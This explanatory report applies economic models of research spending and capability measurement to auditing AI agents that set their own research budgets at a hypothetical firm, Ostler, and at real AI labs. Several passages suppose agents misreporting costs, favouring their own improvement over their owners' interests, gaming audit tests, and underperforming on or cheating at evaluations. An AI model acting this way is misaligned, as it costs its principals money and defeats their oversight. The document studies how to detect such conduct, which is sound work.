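The pension fund can use an industry average to see what other firms spend, but that amount may not be profitable. To work out the profitable amount, the fund needs a model of how much research earns.

### The share that maximizes profit

A firm that serves its owners should increase its research spending until the last dollar spent brings back one dollar of profit. In 1954 Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner worked out what this implies for advertising, and the same algebra applies to research that attracts customers.

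Take an invented AI company called Quill, which sells $1 billion a year of access to its model. Its profit is *pQ* − *cQ* − *R*, where *p* is the price, *Q* the quantity sold, *c* the cost of serving one more unit, and *R* research spending. At the best level of research, one more dollar of *R* sells just enough extra units, at a profit of *p* − *c* each, to earn the dollar back. Multiplying both sides of that condition by *R*/*pQ* gives

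*R*/*pQ* = *k* × (*p* − *c*)/*p*,

where *k* is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when research rises by 1%. The last factor is the profit margin on one more sale. If a 1% price rise loses Quill *e*% of its sales, the most profitable margin is 1/*e*, so

research ÷ sales = *k* ÷ *e*.

Suppose Quill loses 2% of its sales if it raises its price by 1%, and gains 0.6% if it spends 1% more on research. It should then spend 30% of its sales revenue on research (0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3).

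*A simple model of R&D* (Lee, 2002) extends the rule by splitting the response to research into how much research improves the product and how much that improvement raises sales. Quill's 0.6 could come from quality rising 0.3% for each 1% increase in research, and sales rising 2% for each 1% increase in quality. If AI agents became better researchers and raised the first number to 0.4, the justified share would rise from 30% to 40% with no change in what customers want.

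Nobody knows *k* in advance, and agents that want a larger budget have a reason to overstate it. But the fund can check their estimate against sales. If *k* is 0.6, doubling research should raise sales by about half.

### Five years or one year

The rule so far treats research as if its benefits ended within the year. In *Optimal Advertising Policy under Dynamic Conditions*, Nerlove and Arrow (1962) treated advertising as building a stock of goodwill that fades over time. Replace goodwill with research knowledge that loses a fraction *d* of its value each year, and let *i* be the yearly return that investors require. A dollar held in the stock then has to earn *d* + *i* a year, so the most profitable stock is (*k*/*e*) × sales ÷ (*d* + *i*). Keeping it level means replacing a fraction *d* every year, which gives

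research ÷ sales = (*k*/*e*) × *d*/(*d* + *i*).

These results for Quill assume that investors require a return of 10% a year. A model loses value at a rate of 20% a year if it stays competitive for five years on average, and 100% a year if it stays competitive for one.

| | Five years | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable stock of knowledge | $1 billion | $273 million |
| Yearly research | $200 million | $273 million |
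| Share of sales | 20% | 27% |

The shorter life raises the share by only about a third because Quill can respond by settling for a smaller stock. If it had to develop the same product each time, a product that lasts a fifth as long would need five times the yearly research. If customers would leave Quill unless it kept the full $1 billion stock, replacing that stock every year would take all of its revenue. A frontier AI company may be closer to that position than to the one in the table.

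The exact pattern of ageing matters less. If Quill's models kept their full value and then lost all of it at once, the shares would be 24% and 29%.

Growth matters more. When sales grow by 50% a year, the stock of knowledge has to grow with them, which raises the justified shares to 70% for five-year knowledge and 41% for one-year knowledge. The order reverses because the long-lived stock is larger, so expanding it by half costs more. A fast-growing company can have good reason to spend far more than a mature one, but the fund should expect the share to fall when growth slows.

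One year is the better guess for today's models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch concludes that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage if its models' capability stayed fixed. Anthropic's heavy dependence on models less than six months old also supports the shorter figure. But what a company learns from experiments can stay useful longer than the model it was meant for, so the right figure for all of its research may lie between the two columns.

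The 10% return is also a guess, though interest rates on chip debt provide some evidence. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic is leasing for five years. The riskiest $4.5 billion, which the chip supplier Broadcom does not guarantee, pays 8.5% interest, and shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders. If Quill's investors required 20%, its spending shares would fall to 15% and 25%. A lease that long would also span five generations of one-year models, so a company may still be paying for the chips long after the research that first justified them has lost its value.

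Ostler needs a different version of the rule because, under its fixed fee, research pays only by cutting costs. The formula becomes

research = *s* × running costs × *d*/(*d* + *i*),

where *s* is the percentage saved for each 1% added to the stock of research. Ostler spends $50 million a year on answering passengers and running its own agents. To justify $20 million of research on one-year models, *s* would have to be 0.44, which means that doubling the stock of research would cut those running costs by about 26%. With five-year models it would have to cut them by 34%. If past research saved much less than that, Ostler's agents are overspending unless they can show some other benefit, such as a better chance of renewing the contract.

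### Training against inference

Another benchmark comes from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), which argues that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training a model and on running it. The reason is that they can often improve results either by training the model for longer or by having it do more work on each answer.

The argument began with the coincidence that training and inference used about the same amount of compute each year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, or 36 trillion a year. A leading model at the time was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token took about three times as much compute to process in training as in inference. Training therefore used as much compute as about 30 trillion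 tokens of inference, close to the 36 trillion OpenAI generated in a year.

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference at the same quality, it can switch to 10 units of each and cut the total from 101 to 20. More generally, suppose multiplying training by 10^β lets the developer divide inference by 10^α. At the cheapest mix, a small shift in either direction saves nothing, so β times the training compute equals α times the inference compute. Training's share of the two is then

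α/(α + β).

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, training should get two-thirds of the total. A developer that split 300 units evenly could get the same quality from about 283 by giving training two-thirds. Training and inference compute would differ by more than a factor of ten only if α and β did.

Epoch's evidence on particular techniques suggests smaller differences. Training a smaller model on more data than usual takes up to about 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute and saves up to 0.7 in inference, which would put training's share at 37%. When answers are easy to check, generating many and picking a correct one can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute with six of inference compute, which would put training's share at 67%. These figures are rough because the formula needs the rate at which training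 and inference compute substitute for each other at the developer's current mix, and the table gives the largest possible shifts.

Whether the argument still holds depends on what counts as training. The figures for final runs in this table are Denain and Wu's estimates. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the training and inference periods do not match exactly.

| | Final runs as a share of final runs plus inference | All R&D compute as a share of R&D plus inference |
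|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 22% | 74% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 39–46% | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | about 70% | 95% |

The prediction is reasonably accurate for final runs, where all three companies are within a factor of four of an even split. It fails for R&D as a whole at Z.ai, where R&D compute cost about twenty times as much as inference. OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025 is not strong evidence for the argument, because most R&D compute goes to experiments. The trade-off doesn't cover experiments, since they don't let today's model give the same answer more cheaply.

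The trade-off may also have weakened since 2024. Epoch AI lists step-by-step reasoning as a way to reduce training by using more inference. But developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so more training can come with more inference instead of replacing it. The argument also assumes that one company pays for both training and inference. When Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, OpenAI had little reason to train longer just to lower Microsoft's bill.

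By this rule, the agents at Ostler may be training too little. They spend $15 million on tailoring and the final run, and $50 million on inference. If the one-for-one trade-off held, they could spend about $27 million on each and save $10 million a year. The fund could accept a proposal to do this on the condition that inference costs fall. The rule does not support the other $15 million, which pays for experiments.

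### Races and spillovers

None of these benchmarks includes a rival's reaction. Economists have modelled this rivalry as a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumes that each firm commits a lump sum at the start, and that a larger sum makes an early discovery more likely. Each firm ignores that its own success would make its rivals' research worthless, so together the firms spend more than they would if one owner controlled them all.

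In a simpler contest, Quill and one rival compete for $100 million of profit, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined research. The table gives Quill's expected profit after paying for research.

| | Rival spends $25 million | Rival spends $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Quill spends $25 million | $25 million | $46 million |
| Quill spends $10 million | $19 million | $40 million |

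Quill and its rival each do better by spending $25 million, whatever the other does. So both spend it, and each ends up with $25 million instead of the $40 million it could have had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pension fund that owned both firms would want both to cut back, while one that owned only Quill would want Quill to keep spending.

Another competitor can raise or lower each firm's research spending, depending on when firms pay for the research. In Loury's model, firms commit the money up front, and each spends less when a rival joins because its chance of winning falls, though the discovery tends to come sooner. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) model, firms pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and each spends more when there are more rivals. AI companies do both, since they sign five-year leases for chips but can cancel an experiment at short notice. Both economic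 models also assume a single prize, so they probably exaggerate how much is at stake in each generation of AI models, where several companies sell competing products at once and the loser of one round can win the next.

Competition doesn't always raise research spending. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared British industries from 1973 to 1994 and found an inverted U: patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They attribute the rise to firms that are level with each other and innovate to escape competition, and the fall to firms far behind, which have less to gain from catching up if competition will remove most of the profit. The relationship is hard to estimate because research also changes who survives to compete. Levin and Reiss list demand, technological opportunity, and how well firms can keep the benefits of their discoveries as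 factors that shape both research and market structure. For an auditor, this implies that rivalry best explains heavy spending at a firm that is level with its competitors, and that heavy spending at a firm with a long lead, or no realistic chance of catching up, needs another explanation.

Race models also leave out what rivals learn from each other. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated this learning from the effect of competition, which is possible because firms with similar technology don't always sell to the same customers. It measured closeness in technology by the firms' patents and closeness in markets by their lines of business. A competitor's research tended to lower a firm's market value, while research by firms with similar technology tended to raise its productivity. The second effect was larger. Research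 returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it, which suggests that American firms were doing too little research.

AI companies learn from each other. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Economists would usually count this as a benefit to society that Anthropic fails to capture. But Bloom and colleagues did not measure the dangers of faster AI development, and someone worried about those dangers could count the same spread of knowledge as a harm. Amodei acknowledges this problem for a company that hopes to set a good example by leading, since "being ahead also accelerates the field".

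### The case that rivals force the spending

Rivalry can greatly raise the share of sales that a company is justified in spending on research, even when nobody is acting against the owners' interests. Suppose that, of the 0.6% in sales that Quill gains from 1% more research, 0.4% is taken from rivals and 0.2% is new business. Quill, acting alone, is then right to spend 27% of sales on one-year models. If all the companies could agree to limit research while still competing on price, the right share would be 9%. Quill's managers could therefore believe that the industry spends three times as much as it should and still be right not to cut their own budget.

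According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI systems automate the development of their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limiting the pace of progress would require coordination, which he says would buy time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. When Anthropic published its July measurements, it noted that it would expect the numbers to change if companies coordinated on pacing.

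Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that fully automated AI development could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Fortune (2026) reports that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. Some people at other companies see the problem the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Axios also reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

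Commercial facts support this explanation, even if it is also convenient. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from recent models, its customers can leave at any time, and it has promised to pay for far more compute than it uses today. Falling a year behind could ruin a company in that position, and its owners would have good reason to complain if it let that happen.

Anthropic may still have some choice about how much to spend, despite pressure from rivals. Amodei says that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, it has some room to slow down. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so one slower year would not have bankrupted it.

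Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leader benefits from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, and that skeptics saw the call as business strategy. A company's statement that it would slow down if others did is therefore weak evidence of what it would do. The company risks little by making it while the others show no sign of slowing.

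### Telling rivalry from self-serving growth

The fund needs observations for which the two explanations make different predictions. In this table, "self-serving growth" means that the agents value their own improvement beyond what it earns the owners.

| What happens | If rivalry drives research spending | If self-serving growth drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals make a large and lasting cut | Falls | Changes little |
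| The firm wins a long exclusive contract | Falls, then rises before renewal | Changes little |
| A better model becomes cheap to rent | The firm rents it | The firm keeps building its own |
| An enforced limit applies to every firm | Falls | Falls |
| AI agents make research more productive | Rises | Rises |
| Customers leave and chips stand idle | Often rises | Rises |

The first test is not very informative unless rivals cut their spending by a large amount. In the contest above, if the rival cut its spending from $25 million to $10 million, Quill's most profitable response would be to cut its own from $25 million to about $22 million. An auditor could easily mistake a cut that small for no response. If the rival cut to $1 million, Quill's most profitable response would be to cut to $9 million. The rival's cut also has to look permanent, because a short pause by a rival is a chance to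 get ahead.

The rivals' cut would be a weaker test if it came from a collapse in demand for AI, because every company would then have less reason to do research. A power failure or a delayed chip delivery that affected only the rivals would make a better test. The auditor should check the dollars Quill spends on research as well as the share, because winning the rivals' customers would also lower the share.

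A coordinated slowdown would show more about why a company had been spending so much if it were voluntary, with rivals slowing down and the company free to carry on. If governments enforced it, companies would cut capability research whatever their motives, so the shift that Anthropic expects in its figures would not explain its earlier spending. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. A company could still make its explanation easier to test by publishing a figure in advance, such as how far its research compute would fall if its three closest rivals halved theirs.

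The effect of rivals is easier to test at Ostler because it competes for the railway's business only when the contract is up for renewal. Suppose the contract runs for five years and a model stays competitive for one year. Research in the first three years might save money, but it would do little to win the next contract. If Ostler is spending to beat rivals, its research spending should rise in the last year or two and fall after renewal. Spending that stayed high every year would need a different justification. Agents that knew about this test could time their spending to pass it, but they would have to give up research in the early years.

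The auditor can also look at what the money buys. Rivalry gives Ostler a reason to improve the answers that passengers hear, but much less reason to improve the planning ability of the agents that set the budget. The auditor can also check whether Ostler builds its own models when renting would be better. If another company's model does Ostler's work better for less, a firm serving its owners would normally switch to it. Ostler might have a good reason to keep building its own, such as avoiding dependence on a supplier that also sells refund services, but the agents should have to justify that choice.

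Some increases in spending fit both explanations, and the most important happens when AI makes researchers more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company then has a strong incentive to scale up research compute in proportion. He uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so doubling effective labour alone raises progress by 46%. The extra labour also makes each chip more useful for research, and if every unit of progress stays equally valuable, the most profitable response is to double compute as well. At Ostler, better research agents could therefore justify raising spending on experiments from $15 million to $30 million. Core self-improvement would rise from 25% to 37% of compute, without any pressure from rivals or any change in the agents' loyalty.

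The two causes can also reinforce each other. If the AI managers at several rival firms overspend on their own systems, their models improve faster, and a manager that acts only in its owners' interest has to spend more to keep up. Even human-run firms in that market might match the increase, so comparing Ostler with them would no longer show that anything was wrong.

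## Measuring how fast the systems improve instead of what they cost

An auditor may never prove why Ostler's agents spend $20 million a year on research, but can more easily find out how much the research improved the models. If the models barely improved, the pension fund got little for its money, whatever the motive. If they improved enormously on a small budget, the fund has a far more capable manager than it thinks, and a spending report would give it no reason to check. Spending matters to principals partly because it is a rough sign of how capable the systems will become.

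Testing capability also avoids much of the accounting. An outsider can test a model without sorting log entries or dividing joint costs, and Ostler's agents can't change the score by recording an experiment as customer service. But a test doesn't show what caused an improvement or who paid for it.

### Scores, task lengths and compute efficiency

A single test is useful only for a while. A weak model and a very weak one both score near zero, and a strong model and a very strong one both score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, got around this by combining about 40 tests and 200 models. They give each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Ignoring lucky guesses, the expected score is

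score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Suppose two tests have a slope of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 4. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, while a model with a capability of 3 should score 95% and 27%. The method finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit real scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. In simulations, it reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months.

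Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Ostler's agents may therefore have improved more slowly at judging refund disputes.

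METR measures how long a task a model can complete. People with relevant expertise first do the tasks against the clock, and then models attempt them. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. To find it, they fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

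where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. If *b* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds, so a long horizon doesn't mean that a model can safely settle claims unsupervised.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. A year of tenfold growth would take Opus 4.5's horizon past 48 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR had found that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming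 harder to measure.

*Compute efficiency* describes how much training compute a model needs to reach a given score. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability scores with the compute used to train them, and separated the gains due to larger runs from those due to better methods. They found that each year developers needed about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. If that trend held, Ostler could reproduce its $5 million model a year later for about $830,000.

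The sixfold figure probably overstates the savings. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out supporting work such as generating synthetic data, so a developer that moves compute into that work looks more efficient than it is. A final run's compute also excludes the experiments used to find the better methods, and at Ostler those experiments cost three times as much as the run.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

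In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about another measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The tester records the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

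In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on private code that they had not trained on. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone.

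Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in just over five months. Some of the apparent speedup could come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's set of test code is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into fragments.

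Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for safety standards shared across companies on November 30. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Their essay names no outside body to verify compliance, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

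Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, report that Kaplan illustrated this with four OpenAI models and Anthropic's internal capability index.

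| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best capability score. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

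Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, later ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. So about half of the progress (35% to 75%) would have continued. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit might prevent less than half of their progress, because developers would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

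Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the trends are comparable. A company might also raise its loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was. The pension fund would learn little from perplexity if Ostler improved an existing model with reinforcement learning.

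### Better models from smaller training runs

GPT-5 is the clearest case of capability and training compute moving in opposite directions. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet Ho and colleagues estimate that the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was equal to about a year of normal progress.

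Epoch explains this with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the later stages of training. New methods of teaching a model to reason then made the later stages so much more productive that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training were enough to match its performance. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and rivals were already ahead in coding.

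OpenAI's total research spending almost certainly didn't fall. Epoch puts its spending on R&D compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. An outsider who watched only final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of gains came from further training of that model.

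Anthropic's final runs also seem small next to its budget. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of that size would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million, or 1% to 6% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

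*Distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can make a training run look even cheaper. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If Ostler distilled a model that another company had built, its log would show a large improvement from an inexpensive run, though the other company had done most of the work.

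Some gains need little or no training. Reasoning training raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for its successor, o1, and Epoch thinks this training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of that gain came from letting the model think for longer on each question, which raises inference costs. Giving o3 tools such as web search raised its scores with no extra training. Ostler's agents could become much better at settling claims if someone connected them to the railway's delay records.

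### When scores mislead

The newsletter Understanding AI describes how models approached the maximum score on MMLU, a popular test. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. An auditor who relied on MMLU would therefore think that progress had nearly stopped.

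Combining tests postpones the problem, but someone still has to write harder tests. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. One million dollars is a twentieth of Ostler's research budget, and the tests might be out of date a year later.

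*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks also need more specialist knowledge, so a model that had only learned more about programming could appear to have become better at sustaining long tasks.

Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A higher score usually means a better model, but a ten-point gain needn't mean the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. This matters when someone divides improvement by spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If Ostler's research budget grew that fast while its agents followed the general trends, the cost of each point on Epoch's index would quadruple every year, but spending per hour of METR's time horizon would fall by 60%. The fund could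 therefore criticize the agents for waste or praise them, depending on which scale it used.

A scale in dollars or errors, such as the cost of settling a claim correctly, would suit the fund better. It wouldn't measure how well the agents that set the budget can plan, so the fund would also need a general test for those agents.

Outsiders may also be testing the wrong model. Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心. Ostler's agents could likewise use last year's model to answer passengers and a stronger one for planning. The auditor should use the log to list every model Ostler runs, then test them all.

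A model may also behave abnormally during a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose but found many cases of cheating. Ostler's agents might have a reason to hide their capability by underperforming, since a low score avoids attention, or to exaggerate it by cheating, since a high score helps to justify next year's budget. An auditor could make both harder by mixing old refund cases, with known correct answers, into the ordinary claims.

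Finally, Ostler may improve because a supplier improved its product. Suppose Ostler rents its main model and builds its own tools around it. Over a year, the share of test claims it settles correctly rises from 80% to 92%. To separate the supplier's contribution from Ostler's, the auditor can rerun the test with each combination of the old and new model and tools.

| | Last year's rented model | This year's rented model |
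|---|---|---|
| Last year's tools | 80% | 88% |
| This year's tools | 83% | 92% |

The new model adds eight or nine points, depending on whether it is added before or after the new tools, and the tools add three or four. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value does with costs, attributes 8.5 of the 12 points to the supplier and 3.5 to Ostler's own work. The test is cheap only if somebody has kept the old tools and the supplier still offers the old model.

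### Spending and improvement together

The fund learns most by comparing the two kinds of evidence. In this table, "high" and "fast" mean well above comparable firms, over the same period and on the same tests.

| | Fast improvement | Slow improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **High spending** | The research is working. Check whether it improved the railway's service or mainly the agents' own planning. | Waste, an unlucky project or research that has not paid off yet. Check for untested models and deliberate underperformance. |
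| **Low spending** | A cheap new method, a better rented model, or research recorded as customer work. | Ordinary upkeep. Check whether Ostler is falling behind and could lose the contract. |

One year of figures can put a firm in the wrong cell, because experiments often improve only the next model. If Ostler spent heavily in year 1 and released a much better model in year 2, it would look wasteful in the first year and thrifty in the second. Two or three years of figures would be fairer, but that is a long time to wait before asking questions at the current pace of progress.

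Which combination of spending and improvement is most worrying depends on the principal. The pension fund loses money if spending is high and improvement is slow. Someone worried about AI systems escaping human control would care more about fast improvement, even if it cost almost nothing, and would also want to know how much the agents were speeding up their own research.

Fast improvement on low spending most needs investigating, because a spending report would make it look harmless. The auditor could start by putting last year's rented model back into the current system. If most of the gain remains, the supplier isn't the main cause, and the auditor should search the log for large training or data-generation jobs labelled as customer work. If the auditor finds none, the most likely explanation is a cheap new method, which the agents should be able to demonstrate by repeating the improvement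 on an old copy of the system while the auditor watches.

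## Whether a rising share gives early warning of recursive self-improvement

Capability tests detect a speed-up in AI research only after it has produced a better model. The pension fund might detect one sooner from Ostler's computing log, because agents that have become better researchers have a reason to move chips into research before the results arrive. If so, a rising self-improvement share could be an early sign of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster.

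### Cheap researchers and scarce chips

Researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and chips run the tests. Suppose Ostler's agents think of ten ideas a week and have enough compute to test ten. If a better model lets them think of twenty, half go untested, so an extra hour of experiments is worth more than before. The agents should rent more chips or take some from other work.

The model that Tadepalli uses to link labour and compute comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

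pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

"Labour" here includes the help researchers get from AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that AI help is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

If chip prices stay the same, the most profitable response to more labour is to expand compute in proportion. The table starts from Ostler's $15 million of compute for experiments, on the assumption that Ostler rents all the extra chips and leaves its other $65 million of compute unchanged.

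| Labour | Pace if experiments stay at $15m | Pace if experiments grow in proportion | Experiments | Core self-improvement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | $15m | 25% |
| Doubled | 1.46 | 2 | $30m | 37% |
| Four times | 2.14 | 4 | $60m | 52% |
| Eight times | 3.14 | 8 | $120m | 68% |

The formula also gives a rough condition for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the labour that Ostler's agents can supply. With a fixed number of chips, the pace of progress rises by 46% if new ideas are no harder to find. Progress therefore keeps speeding up as long as each doubling makes new ideas less than 46% harder to find; beyond that, it slows down. If Ostler also doubles its research compute each time, this threshold rises to 100%, so a rising share can help cause the loop as well as being a sign of it.

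### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

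Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, which METR said may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

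METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that outsiders can't check the rest of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

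Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so doubling its growth through better methods alone requires finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods also takes compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

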